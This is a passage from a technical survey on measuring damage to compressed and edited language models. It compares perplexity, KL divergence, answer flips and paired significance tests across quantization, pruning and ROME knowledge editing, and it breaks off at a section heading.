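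Flips also track KL divergence closely. Across the models and schemes on MMLU, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98.

Some flips occur without any intervention. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the unmodified Llama 3.1 8B Instruct twice on a suite of 25,282 questions with the same command, and 1.3% of the scores flipped. Changing the serving software or hardware raised this to as much as 2.8%. The cause is 16-bit arithmetic, in which the order of additions affects the result. A flip rate of 3% is therefore hard to distinguish from no change, but a rate of 6% or more is not.

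### Why gains and losses nearly balance

It seems odd that a model damaged by quantization gains almost as many correct answers as it loses. On a four-choice question, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, but only one of the three possible changes to a wrong answer corrects it.

Dutta and colleagues explain the balance with the top margin, the difference in probability between the model's first and second choices. A small disturbance can swap the two choices only if the margin is small, and margins are smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 on questions it got right and 0.43 on questions it got wrong. Wrong answers should therefore change more often, and after 4-bit quantization with bitsandbytes, 13.2% of them changed, compared with 5.0% of the right answers.

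This model originally answered 63.2% of the questions correctly. It changed 5.0% of those answers, a loss of 3.2% of all questions. It also changed 13.2% of the 36.8% it had gotten wrong, or 4.9% of all questions. About half of those changed answers became correct, a gain of 2.4% of all questions. Random guessing among the other three options would have corrected only a third, but when a model narrowly picks the wrong option, the right one is often its second choice.

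Nothing forces the two sides to be equal. The base version of Llama 2 7B lost 8 points on MMLU under SmoothQuant, with 28.5% of answers flipped. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, write the relation as an identity:

new score = old score + (flips ÷ questions) · (2f − 1)

Here f is the share of flips that are improvements. At f = ½, the score stays the same however many answers flip. We therefore need both the score and the number of flips to determine f, and we can't get that number from the score alone.

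### Does the noise cancel in perplexity?

Dutta and colleagues argue that perplexity hides changes in the same way, because a gain on one token can cancel a loss on another. They plotted the change in log-probability for each token of WikiText-2 under four quantization schemes and found it roughly symmetric around zero, as if quantization had simply added noise. They conclude that symmetric noise of any size leaves perplexity unchanged. To illustrate, they added Gaussian noise to the log-probabilities of Llama 2 13B chat. The last column below, added here, is 5.70 multiplied by the exponential of the KL.

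| Standard deviation of the noise | Reported perplexity | KL divergence (nats) | True token ranked first | Perplexity implied by the KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.70 | 0.00 | 61.3% | 5.70 |
| 1 | 5.70 | 0.20 | 58.2% | 7.0 |
| 3 | 5.70 | 1.86 | 42.5% | 37 |
| 5 | 5.70 | 5.67 | 21.5% | 1,650 |

The reported column leaves out the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Suppose we add independent noise ε, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to the logit of every token (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). The new probability of token i is

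q(i) = p(i) · exp(ε(i)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(j) · exp(ε(j))

and its logarithm is

ln q(i) = ln p(i) + ε(i) − ln Z

The noise term ε(i) averages to zero, as Dutta and colleagues say. But ln Z does not. The exponential function curves upwards, so positive noise adds more to the sum Z than negative noise of the same size takes away. For small σ, the average works out to

average of ln Z ≈ (σ²/2) · (1 − Σ p²)

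Log-perplexity is expected to rise by this amount, whatever the true token is. Under this kind of noise, the expected KL(p‖q) is the same nonzero amount, because KL averages ln p − ln q over the source model's tokens, and ε cancels there too. The sum Σp² is close to 1 when one token has almost all the probability and close to 0 when the probability is spread over many tokens, so noise raises both quantities the most where the model is uncertain.

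With σ = 0.2, a typical token's probability changes by about 20% (less if the model is nearly certain of it). Perplexity still rises, but by at most 2% (1% if Σp² is 0.5), because the averaging shrinks the change by a factor of ten or more.

The constant 5.70 in the table therefore suggests that perplexity was calculated from noisy log-probabilities that had not been renormalised. The KL calculation must have used renormalised ones, because otherwise the average KL would also have been close to zero. If both calculations used the same text, perplexity should have risen to about 7.0 with the least noise and above 1,600 with the most. Dutta and colleagues say they are unsure whether Gaussian noise represents compression accurately, but they call it a good analogy.

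The analogy is in fact quite good once the probabilities add up. It predicts that the log-perplexity change and the KL should match, which they roughly did for Llama 3 8B at 4 and 2 bits. llama.cpp also gives figures for Llama 2 7B on WikiText-2:

| Format | Log-perplexity change | KL divergence | 1st percentile of change in true token's probability | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q6_K, about 6 bits | 0.0024 | 0.0021 | −4.2 points | +3.8 points |
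| q4_K_M, about 4 bits | 0.0141 | 0.0127 | −11.4 points | +7.8 points |
| q2_K, about 2 bits | 0.103 | 0.109 | −39.8 points | +18.1 points |

The documentation recommends using the percentiles to distinguish noise from damage, and treats symmetric percentiles as a sign that quantization is "essentially just adding noise". That test seems too strict, because symmetric noise in the logits can also produce asymmetric percentiles. For example, a token with a probability of 0.95 can lose up to 95 percentage points but gain at most 5.

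The same thing happens if we think of the noise as acting on the weights. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that for small rounding errors

expected PPL(q) ≈ PPL(p) + Σ α · t²

where the sum runs over layers, t is the size of the rounding error relative to the layer's weights, and α is a constant that measures how sensitive the model is to errors in that layer. The formula predicted the measured perplexity of Llama 3.1 8B well from 3 to 8 bits. It requires either that the rounding errors average to zero or that the source weights sit at a local minimum of perplexity. In both cases the terms proportional to t drop out, and the terms proportional to t² remain.

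For perplexity to stay exactly the same, the quantized model has to predict some true tokens better, by enough on average to offset ln Z. In an extreme case, two equally common tokens swap probabilities. More realistically, further training can improve the predictions, as when Google's quantization-aware version of Gemma 3 ended up with a lower perplexity than its source. There is no reason to expect rounding alone to favour the tokens to which the source model gave too little probability.

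### A small rise in perplexity, many changed predictions

The abstract of *Accuracy is Not All You Need* calls accuracy and perplexity "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating compressed models. That conclusion still holds after the correction, because the rise in perplexity is proportional to the square of the noise, while the number of changed predictions is roughly proportional to the noise. Halving the noise cuts the rise in perplexity to a quarter but only roughly halves the number of changed predictions.

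Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured this on 802 copies of 19 models, altered by methods including quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. For small changes, KL is about half the variance of the shift in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability under p. For independent noise, this expression gives the formula above. The gap between the top two tokens shifts in proportion to the noise, so the share of positions where the top-ranked token changes should grow as the square root of KL. On any one model and text, it nearly did so up to a KL of about 0.25 nats. Felicio also calls these changes flips, but they include changes from one wrong token to another.

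Compression also resembled random noise in how it changed the gap between the top two tokens. Where they were close, it narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it, with a median share of 50.4%.

llama.cpp's figures for Llama 3 8B show how lopsided the two measures become near the source model. The 8-bit version has a perplexity only 0.04% higher, but its top-ranked token differs at 2.3% of positions. Going from 6 bits to 4 bits multiplies the KL by almost six and only doubles the share of changed top tokens, from 4.0% to 8.1%. A quantization method that cuts the rise in perplexity by three quarters may sound almost lossless, and still leave half of the changes in place.

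The share of top tokens that changed at a given average KL varied fourfold between models and texts, because a few positions with a very large divergence can dominate the average. On GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, a given KL meant far fewer changes than on Wikipedia text. Felicio therefore prefers total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. When two compressed models were scored on different texts or built from different source models, KL misordered the pair 10.8% of the time and total variation 1.3%. When the source model and text were the same, both measures almost always ranked the pair correctly.

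### Counting the answers that both models get right

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) proposes another measure, correctness agreement, which is the share of questions that the source model and the quantized model both answer correctly. If both models have an accuracy of 60%, their agreement can lie anywhere between 20% and 60%, so models with equal accuracy can differ widely in which questions they answer correctly.

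They quantized Llama 3.2 3B, Vicuna 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B into eight llama.cpp formats, from 8 bits down to 2, and tested them on ARC, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC include these:

| Version | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | Accuracy | Correctness agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 6.45 | 81.1% | – |
| Q8_0, 8-bit | 8.12 | 64.2% | 62.0% |
| Q4_K, 4-bit | 8.35 | 64.5% | 61.9% |
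| Q2_K, 2-bit | 12.56 | 62.8% | 59.3% |

Rababah and colleagues conclude that no quantized model acts identically to its source, but most of the differences they report are hard to attribute to quantization. Perplexity rises by 26% at 8 bits (25% to 27% across the four models) and by only another 3% at 4 bits. The rise at 8 bits is about 0.23 nats, while the llama.cpp developers measured 0.0004 nats for Llama 3 8B in the same format. Vicuna's accuracy on ARC also rises at 8 bits, from 59.4% to 69.9%. The likely reason for these jumps is that the source models ran under different settings from the quantized ones, perhaps in another program with another window length. The comparisons among the quantized versions are more trustworthy, and they show little change between 8 and 4 bits.

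Correctness agreement also needs the two accuracies beside it. The highest value in the study is 68.2%, for Mistral at 6 bits on ARC, and Rababah and colleagues read it as a flip rate of 31.8%. That figure counts every question that both models got wrong as a flip. The actual rate is the sum of the two accuracies minus twice the agreement:

80.8% + 71.0% − 2 · 68.2% = 15.4%

Khan and T avoid the problem with the baseline by running every version through the same code. They tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. The 8-bit copy scored 49.5% against the original's 49.6%, but 5.0% of its answers were different. A copy at 6.25 bits per weight scored 49.8%, and its answers differed from the 8-bit copy's on 15.8% of questions. These shares include changes from one wrong answer to another. Larger models change less at the same precision, so 15.8% is probably near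 the upper end of the change caused by 6-bit quantization.

### Comparing whole distributions

Flips need questions with known answers. KL divergence doesn't, and a program can compute it on the same held-out text as perplexity. llama.cpp does this in two runs:

1. Run the source model over the text and save its logits at every position to a file.
2. Run the quantized model over the same text, with the same windows. At each position, convert both sets of logits into probabilities, compute KL(p‖q) over the whole vocabulary, and average over positions.

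Unlike perplexity, this comparison detects a change even if the true token's probability stays the same. Both models receive the same prefixes from the true text, so any difference between their distributions comes from quantization or from differences in arithmetic. The program also reports how often the two models rank the same token first and the typical change in the true token's probability.

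Numerical precision matters when the models are close. llama.cpp stores the logits as 16-bit integers to save space, and in its main Llama 3 8B table this alone gives the source model a KL of 0.00055 from itself. The 8-bit version's KL is 0.00136, so a good part of it may be storage error. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* finds that the official PyTorch routine is least reliable for near-identical models like these, and that computing KL directly from the logits removes the error at 16-bit (FP16) and 32-bit precision.

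The acceptable KL depends on the purpose. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) added increasing amounts of noise to models and tested them on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and retrieval. All the models kept their accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01. The 6-bit version of Llama 3 8B has a KL of 0.0055, which is within that limit, but its top-ranked token differs from the source model's at 4% of positions.

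KL measures how much a model has changed, but Nikolić and colleagues show that it is a poor predictor of whether the model got worse. They compared 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter coding model, on benchmarks for coding, mathematics, tool use and instruction following. The table gives rank correlations with the average benchmark score, where −1 would mean that the measure ranks the versions perfectly by quality.

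| Versions compared | KL, Qwen | Log-perplexity change, Qwen | KL, Devstral | Log-perplexity change, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.68 | −0.86 | −0.87 |
| Closest to the source (17 and 16 versions) | 0.00 | +0.09 | −0.24 | −0.25 |

Perplexity and KL can both be used to identify badly damaged models, but not to rank the good ones. Among the versions closest to the source, KL still correlated with the number of flips (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but had little relation to their direction. The near-zero correlations should be read with caution, because Nikolić and colleagues defined "close" as the range of KL in which the correlation was no longer significant, which partly builds in the result, and small differences in quality are hard to rank with 17 models. They also repeated the analysis with a definition based on benchmark scores. Even so, replacing perplexity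 with KL won't help someone choose the better of two good quantized models, though it does help someone who wants a copy that behaves like the original.

### Error bars on paired differences

If quantization changes perplexity by only a percent or so, the change could be due to chance. llama.cpp reports a perplexity of 6.232 ± 0.038 for the unquantized Llama 3 8B and 6.407 ± 0.039 for the 4-bit version. On the log scale, the change is 0.0277 nats, and each measurement has an uncertainty of about 0.0061 nats. If the two measurements were independent, the uncertainty of their difference would be √(0.0061² + 0.0061²) = 0.0086 nats, and the change would be about three times that.

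But the two models score the same tokens and mostly find the same ones hard, so the measurements are far from independent. A better calculation takes the difference for each token first:

d(i) = ln p(token i | prefix i) − ln q(token i | prefix i)

The mean of d is the log-perplexity change, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √N. Equivalently,

Var(difference) = Var(p's score) + Var(q's score) − 2 · Cov(p's score, q's score)

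The correlation between the two scores is 99.34%, so the last term removes nearly all of the variance. The paired uncertainty is 0.0007 nats, one-twelfth of the unpaired uncertainty. Without pairing, the same precision would require about 150 times as much text.

(Even the paired error bar is a little optimistic, since the formula treats neighbouring tokens as independent. It also covers only the choice of sample from this kind of text, and tells us nothing about code or dialogue.)

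Benchmark accuracy needs the same treatment. Kübler and colleagues use a version of McNemar's test, which compares two proportions measured on the same subjects. They exclude every question on which the two models score the same and test whether the remaining scores flip more often in one direction. If quantization did no net harm, each flip would be equally likely to be from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

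They tried this on two 8-bit versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. One stores the weights and activations in an 8-bit format. The other leaves the weights unchanged and uses 8 bits for the attention computation and its cache of earlier tokens. The flip rates were almost the same, 8.7% and 9.0%. In the first model the flips nearly balanced, and accuracy rose by 0.04 points. In the second, about 1,240 answers went from right to wrong and 1,040 from wrong to right, a loss of 0.79 points. If the original and quantized models are given separate error bars, the loss is less than two standard errors, and many researchers would dismiss it. In the paired comparison the loss is more than four standard errors, and a model without real damage would lose that much by chance about once in 60,000 tests.

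## Pruned models that predict text well and lose facts

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero, which saves memory and computation. Researchers call the share of weights removed the sparsity.

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of the activations it acts on, measured on a small sample of text, and removes the weights with the smallest products. SparseGPT also uses sample text, and adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the missing ones. None of these methods retrains the model. They can remove weights anywhere in a matrix or follow a pattern that suits the hardware, such as keeping two of every four neighbouring weights.

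### How averaging hides a large loss

Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, because grammar or the last few words nearly determine them. A few depend on a fact, such as the year of a battle. If pruning damages only the predictions that depend on facts, perplexity hardly changes, because it averages over all tokens.

Suppose the log-probability of 1% of the tokens in a text falls by 3 nats each. Their probabilities fall by a factor of about 20, say from 0.80 to 0.04, so the model has mostly lost those answers. Log-perplexity rises by only 0.01 · 3 = 0.03, and perplexity by 3%. Storing Llama 3 8B in about 4 bits per weight raised log-perplexity by a similar amount, 0.028, through small changes all over the text, so perplexity alone is not enough to tell the two kinds of damage apart.

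Any group of tokens, like the early tokens in a window, counts toward perplexity only in proportion to its share of the text, however much it matters to users. The loss of facts therefore barely changes perplexity, even if the model doesn't get better at predicting other tokens.

### Facts fail before perplexity rises much

Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing LLMs*, gave early evidence of this in pruned models. They tested compressed versions of Vicuna, a family of chat models built on LLaMA, on a set of existing benchmarks they call LLM-KICK. Perplexity did not change significantly until pruning had removed 45–60% of the weights, but factual recall failed much earlier. The table gives accuracy for Vicuna 7B on FreebaseQA, where the model has to write answers to trivia questions from memory, and on MMLU, a four-choice exam.

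| Sparsity | FreebaseQA, SparseGPT | FreebaseQA, Wanda | MMLU, SparseGPT | MMLU, Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 47.1% | 47.1% |
| 20% | 62.4% | 65.2% | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 61.2% | 43.7% | 45.5% |
| 40% | 55.5% | 58.2% | 39.5% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 42.9% | 44.7% | 30.8% | 38.6% |

Jaiswal and colleagues accept a compressed model if it loses no more than 5% of the original's score. On FreebaseQA, none of the pruning methods they tested met that standard at 30–35% sparsity. At 50% sparsity, accuracy fell by about a third.

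After accounting for guessing, pruning hurt performance on MMLU at least as much as on FreebaseQA. The paper describes the MMLU drop as milder because choosing an answer is easier than writing one, and the raw scores did fall less. But guessing alone gets about 25% on MMLU. At 50% sparsity, Wanda lost 38% of the model's advantage over guessing, and SparseGPT lost 74%.

The pruned models could still use facts they were given. When the prompt included documents with evidence for the answer, Vicuna 7B stayed within the 5% limit up to about 40% sparsity, and Vicuna 13B up to about 50%.

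Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, studied which facts disappear first. They damaged eight models in seven ways, including Wanda, SparseGPT and GPTQ, and asked for the capitals of countries. Of the capitals the intact model knew, those that appeared more often alongside their country in Dolma, a large open training collection, tended to survive more damage (median rank correlation 0.42). The result was similar for science questions.

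Rare facts also take up few tokens in held-out text, so perplexity, which averages over tokens, gives the least weight to the knowledge that compression removes first. Wang and Bagci limit their conclusions to short answers, and they measured the effect of rarity in only two recall tasks.

### Choosing an answer and writing it

A multiple-choice test can miss damage too. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B before and after pruning it to 50% sparsity with Wanda. They used 200 questions in each of nine languages from TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering set, and asked each question in two ways. In open generation, the model wrote its answer by greedy decoding, while in multiple choice, they compared the probabilities it gave to four listed answers.

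Open-generation accuracy fell by 1.1 points in English but by 21.3 points in Swahili. Wen and colleagues then looked at questions that the original model had answered correctly in both formats. After pruning, the model could still choose the right answer but could no longer write it for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

In most of these cases the right answer had dropped only a few places in the pruned model's predictions. Its first token had a median rank of 3.5, compared with 17 for questions the original model had already failed. Sampling often recovered the answer. On 100 questions per language, pruning cut greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions with a correct answer among ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%.

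Wen and colleagues did not measure perplexity, but a small drop in the right token's rank would barely change it. If the right token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.20 and two other tokens overtake it, greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, and the loss on that token rises by 0.69 nats. If this happened at one token in a hundred, perplexity would rise by 0.7%.

Wen and colleagues conclude that pruning often lowers an answer's ranking without erasing it. Their experiment can't show this for facts stored in the weights, because every prompt included a passage. The wrong options in the multiple-choice questions were answers to other questions, so a model could probably answer correctly by choosing the option that appeared in the passage. The finding also depends on the model, since pruning hurt the smaller Qwen3 models at least as much on multiple choice as on open generation.

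Wang and Bagci found a smaller gap between the formats without relying on passages. Under compression, a skill typically declined 1.4 times faster when the model had to write a short answer than when it chose from a list.

### Where perplexity ranks compressed models correctly

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) compared perplexity with task scores. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in six ways and tested each version on ten financial tasks. They measured perplexity on WikiText, which they also used for the compression methods that needed sample text. The classification column averages five tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. They left out a sixth, predicting stock movements, because every model was close to guessing. The last column averages four question-answering tasks, most of which require calculations from financial reports and tables.

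| Method | Perplexity | Log-perplexity change | Classification loss (points) | Numerical question-answering loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.22 | – | – | – |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 7.33 | 0.015 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 7.49 | 0.037 | 0.7 | 5.5 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 7.62 | 0.054 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Round-to-nearest, 4-bit | 7.96 | 0.098 | 3.7 | 5.1 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 9.57 | 0.282 | 13.6 | 18.3 |
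| Wanda, 50% | 18.17 | 0.923 | 18.9 | 40.8 |

Perplexity ranks all six methods correctly for classification. For numerical questions it misplaces only GPTQ, which has lower perplexity than AWQ but did worse on all four tasks, by 8.9 points on the hardest. The rank correlation between perplexity and the numerical loss is still 0.83, but someone using perplexity to choose between these two 4-bit models would have picked the worse one for numerical questions.

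GPTQ's low perplexity may come partly from its calibration text. GPTQ uses this text to decide how to round the weights, whereas AWQ uses it only to set scaling factors. A GPTQ model calibrated on WikiText may therefore have an advantage when it is also tested on WikiText.

The table also shows that pruning does not always leave perplexity unchanged. SparseGPT at 50% sparsity raised log-perplexity by 0.28 nats, ten times as much as storing Llama 3 8B at about 4 bits per weight. Jaiswal and colleagues called such rises marginal compared with those from magnitude pruning. Their results at 30% sparsity are better evidence of damage that perplexity misses than their results at 50%, where the rise in perplexity might already have worried a careful reader.

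Perplexity also can't show which skill has suffered. Wanda took numerical accuracy from 62.7% to 21.9%, while classification fell only from 65.4% to 46.5%. It is hard to separate arithmetic from writing here, since a program read the classification answers from label probabilities and the model had to write out its answers to the numerical questions. The original models rarely reached the limit of 2,048 tokens, but the most damaged pruned model did so on about 45% of questions, usually by repeating itself or wandering off track. (Errors can also compound as a model writes.)

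Replacing the WikiText calibration sample with financial questions and answers, without retraining, recovered 8.6 of the 18.3 points lost on numerical questions after pruning with SparseGPT. Using a general sample of web pages gave no consistent gain. What a model retains after pruning therefore depends on the calibration text, and scoring the model on the same kind of text tests what pruning preserved best.

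### A wrong answer with almost no loss

Dilution has an extreme case that one can prove. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, consider a model that reads a string of bits and then has to copy it. Suppose there is an infinite string α such that, for every length, the model copies the start of α with a probability of at least 1 − γ on each bit, where γ is below one half. Then for any ε > 0, at every sufficiently large length there is another string β that the model copies wrongly, although its log-perplexity on β is below

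−ln(1 − γ) + ε

If the model copies α with complete certainty, γ is zero and its log-perplexity on the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as they get longer. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take a long stretch of α and flip one bit to get β.
2. By a continuity theorem from Pasten and colleagues (2025), two inputs of the same length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of places get nearly the same predictions. One flipped bit is a smaller fraction of a longer string.
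3. Given β, the model therefore still prefers the bits of α and writes α, which is wrong in one place.
4. The wrong bit adds a limited loss, and dividing by the length makes it negligible. If the lowest probability the software allows is one in a million, the loss is at most 13.8 nats, or 0.0014 nats per bit over 10,000 bits.

The proof assumes a decoder-only transformer with "compact" position embeddings, meaning roughly that the numbers encoding a token's position stay within a bounded range. Most common schemes qualify. It also assumes greedy decoding and a lower limit on probabilities.

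Veličković and colleagues compute log-perplexity with the model's own output as the prefix, instead of using teacher forcing. This makes no difference if the flipped bit is the last one, because everything the model wrote before it is correct. They tested this case by asking Gemma 3 4B to copy a row of zeros, with or without a final 1. As the rows got longer, the two log-perplexities converged and the chance of copying the final 1 collapsed, although the results were noisy.

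The theorem shows that such strings exist, but not how often they occur in ordinary text or how long they must be for a given model. It also doesn't compare a source model with a modified one. It applies equally to an unpruned model that meets the assumptions, so it is no evidence that pruning creates these blind spots.

The same paper describes another problem, which averaging doesn't cause. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. A model that answered yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and always gave its chosen answer a probability of 0.80 would have a perplexity of 1.65. A model with 85% accuracy that always gave its choice a probability of 0.97 would have a higher perplexity, 1.74, because its few confident mistakes raise perplexity so much.

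Veličković and colleagues observed this while training a small model to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings of the lengths used in training, saved versions of the model with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (correlation −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, versions with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate, and the most accurate version had one of the worst perplexities.

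### Averaging only over the tokens that matter

If easy tokens drown out the important ones, we can leave them out. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, do this for models that read long documents. Their measure, LongPPL, uses a strong second model to pick out the tokens that depend on distant text:

1. The second model predicts each token twice, once from everything before it and once from only the last 4,096 tokens or so.
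2. A program keeps a token if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 nats (a factor of 7.4) and its probability given the full text is above 0.135. The latter condition removes tokens that are hard to predict in any case.
3. The program computes the tested model's perplexity on the remaining tokens only, still giving the tested model the full text.

On a retrieval test where the important tokens are known, these two criteria separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy. In a collection of government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens gained more than 2 nats from distant text. Fang and colleagues scored a range of models on 50 of these reports and correlated the results with three long-context benchmarks. A good measure should have a correlation close to −1 with those benchmarks.

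| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on all tokens | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

The comparison puts plain perplexity at a slight disadvantage, because the models come from different families with different tokenizers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) credits Lu and colleagues with re-establishing perplexity as a measure of long-context ability. They compared ways of extending one base model's context, which is closer to a before-and-after test.

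LongPPL also doesn't suit every text. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) skips documents with fewer than ten selected tokens because their scores are sometimes extreme. On short reasoning texts, *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found that plain perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the outcome it was meant to predict, compared with 0.60 and 0.62 for two versions of LongPPL.

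It would miss most of the losses that Jaiswal and colleagues found, since a model can recall a capital city without using any distant text. For pruning, the selected tokens should be ones that depend on stored facts, such as names and dates, or the answers to a set of questions.

### What the average still detects

Large rises in perplexity usually mean broad damage. In the financial tests, the two methods that raised perplexity most did much worse than the others on both kinds of task. Perplexity tracks accuracy less reliably on some tasks than on others. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, compressed models by replacing weight matrices with simpler approximations, and reports a correlation of 0.77 between perplexity and accuracy on HellaSwag but only 0.20 on BoolQ. Xu attributes the difference partly to scoring, since perplexity is a better guide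 to performance on tasks that score a whole sequence than on those that score a single token.

A large rise in perplexity does not always come with a matching loss of accuracy. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) used seven search algorithms to choose which whole layers to remove. The resulting models' perplexities differed by orders of magnitude, without matching differences in accuracy. When the algorithms chose layers to protect performance on a task, the models with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate (median rank correlation 0.55). That correlation is based on only seven algorithms, so it is weak evidence at most.

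Splitting the score, for example by domain, recovers some of what averaging hides. This takes almost no extra computation, because the scoring program already has the loss for every token. *Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation* (2025) trained Gemma 7B on one set of medical questions and then pruned half of the model. Log-perplexity rose by 0.48 nats on that set and by 0.62 on another medical set. For a model trained on the second set, the rise was again larger on the second set, so pruning did not always affect the training text least.

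One can also split perplexity by type of token. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports LongPPL together with "ShortPPL", which covers tokens that the second model predicts better from nearby text alone. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) reports that a technique for extending Llama 2 7B's context cut perplexity on long arithmetic problems from over 100 to 15.38. On the answer digits alone, however, perplexity was about 16, worse than the 10 that a model would score by guessing evenly among the ten digits.

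## Edited facts: a reliable alarm for collapse, blind to local change

Knowledge editing changes a model's facts deliberately, unlike pruning, which loses them by accident. A developer might use it to make a model name a new president without training it again. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), one of the best-known methods, changes a single weight matrix and is supposed to leave unrelated facts unchanged.

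Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, describe the method in terms of keys and values. When the model reads a phrase such as "The president of USA is", one of its layers produces a vector k, the key. The layer multiplies k by a weight matrix W, and the result, the value, helps determine the next word. To insert a new fact, ROME finds a value v that leads to the new answer, then changes W so that k produces v:

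new W = W + (v − Wk) · kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys that the layer produces on a sample of ordinary text. Multiplying the new W by k gives exactly v. For any other key k′, the layer's output moves by

(v − Wk) · (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The fraction equals 1 when k′ = k and is close to 0 when the two keys have little in common. A successful edit therefore changes the model's predictions after phrases that resemble the edited one and hardly anywhere else.

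### Single edits that ruin a model

A single ROME edit can ruin a language model. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) applied ROME to three models using CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements used to test editing. They made each edit separately on the original model. The edits ruined GPT-2 XL in 77 cases, GPT-J in 85 and Llama 2 7B in 21.

They found these cases with perplexity, because running benchmarks after every edit would have taken far too long. Their test set had only 50 sentences, drawn from web pages, news, books and Wikipedia, and they counted a model as collapsed if its perplexity exceeded 1,000. (Even with so little text, the full set of single-edit experiments took about 43 days on one graphics card.) They then ran benchmarks on the model with the highest perplexity of each kind:

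| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | PIQA before | PIQA after | LAMBADA before | LAMBADA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 68.39 | 179,838 | 70.8% | 52.7% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-J | 50.34 | 184,391 | 75.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 37.25 | 7,751 | 78.5% | 50.9% | 68.1% | 0.1% |

PIQA has two options per question, so these models scored close to chance. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, they got almost none right.

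(The starting perplexities are high because the sentences average about 23 words and the model reads each one without context.)

Perplexity detects collapse well because a collapsed model predicts badly after almost any prefix, so almost any text will reveal the damage. The rise is also large, since crossing the threshold takes at least 2.7 nats per token, about a hundred times the rise from storing Llama 3 8B in 4 bits.

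A more common check, locality, tests whether the model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions, but it can miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL, which changed the manufacturer of Apple's Motion to Microsoft, got a perfect locality score even though perplexity rose to 6,275 and PIQA accuracy fell to 54.6%.

### How far to trust the threshold

To compare perplexity with benchmark scores more broadly, Yang and colleagues edited each model to produce 23 versions with different perplexities. Twenty were spread as evenly as possible between the original value and 1,000, and three were far above 1,000. Versions with higher perplexity generally scored lower on all the tasks, and the rank correlations were statistically significant.

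But the versions are evenly spaced, with neighbours about 50 perplexity points apart. For Llama 2 7B, the first step up from 37 would more than double the perplexity. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about changes of a few percent, the range that most people who report perplexity care about. Yang and colleagues recommend the measure only for drastic changes.

The threshold of 1,000 also misses serious damage. After 107 ordinary edits with MEMIT, a method that spreads ROME's kind of update over several layers, Llama 2 7B had a perplexity of 99.8. Its score on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, had fallen from 18.6% to 1.2%, and its score on part of MMLU had fallen from 36.9% to 28.3%, where guessing would score 25%. Perplexity had risen by a factor of 2.7, so a threshold relative to the original model would have caught the damage.

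### Why ROME collapsed

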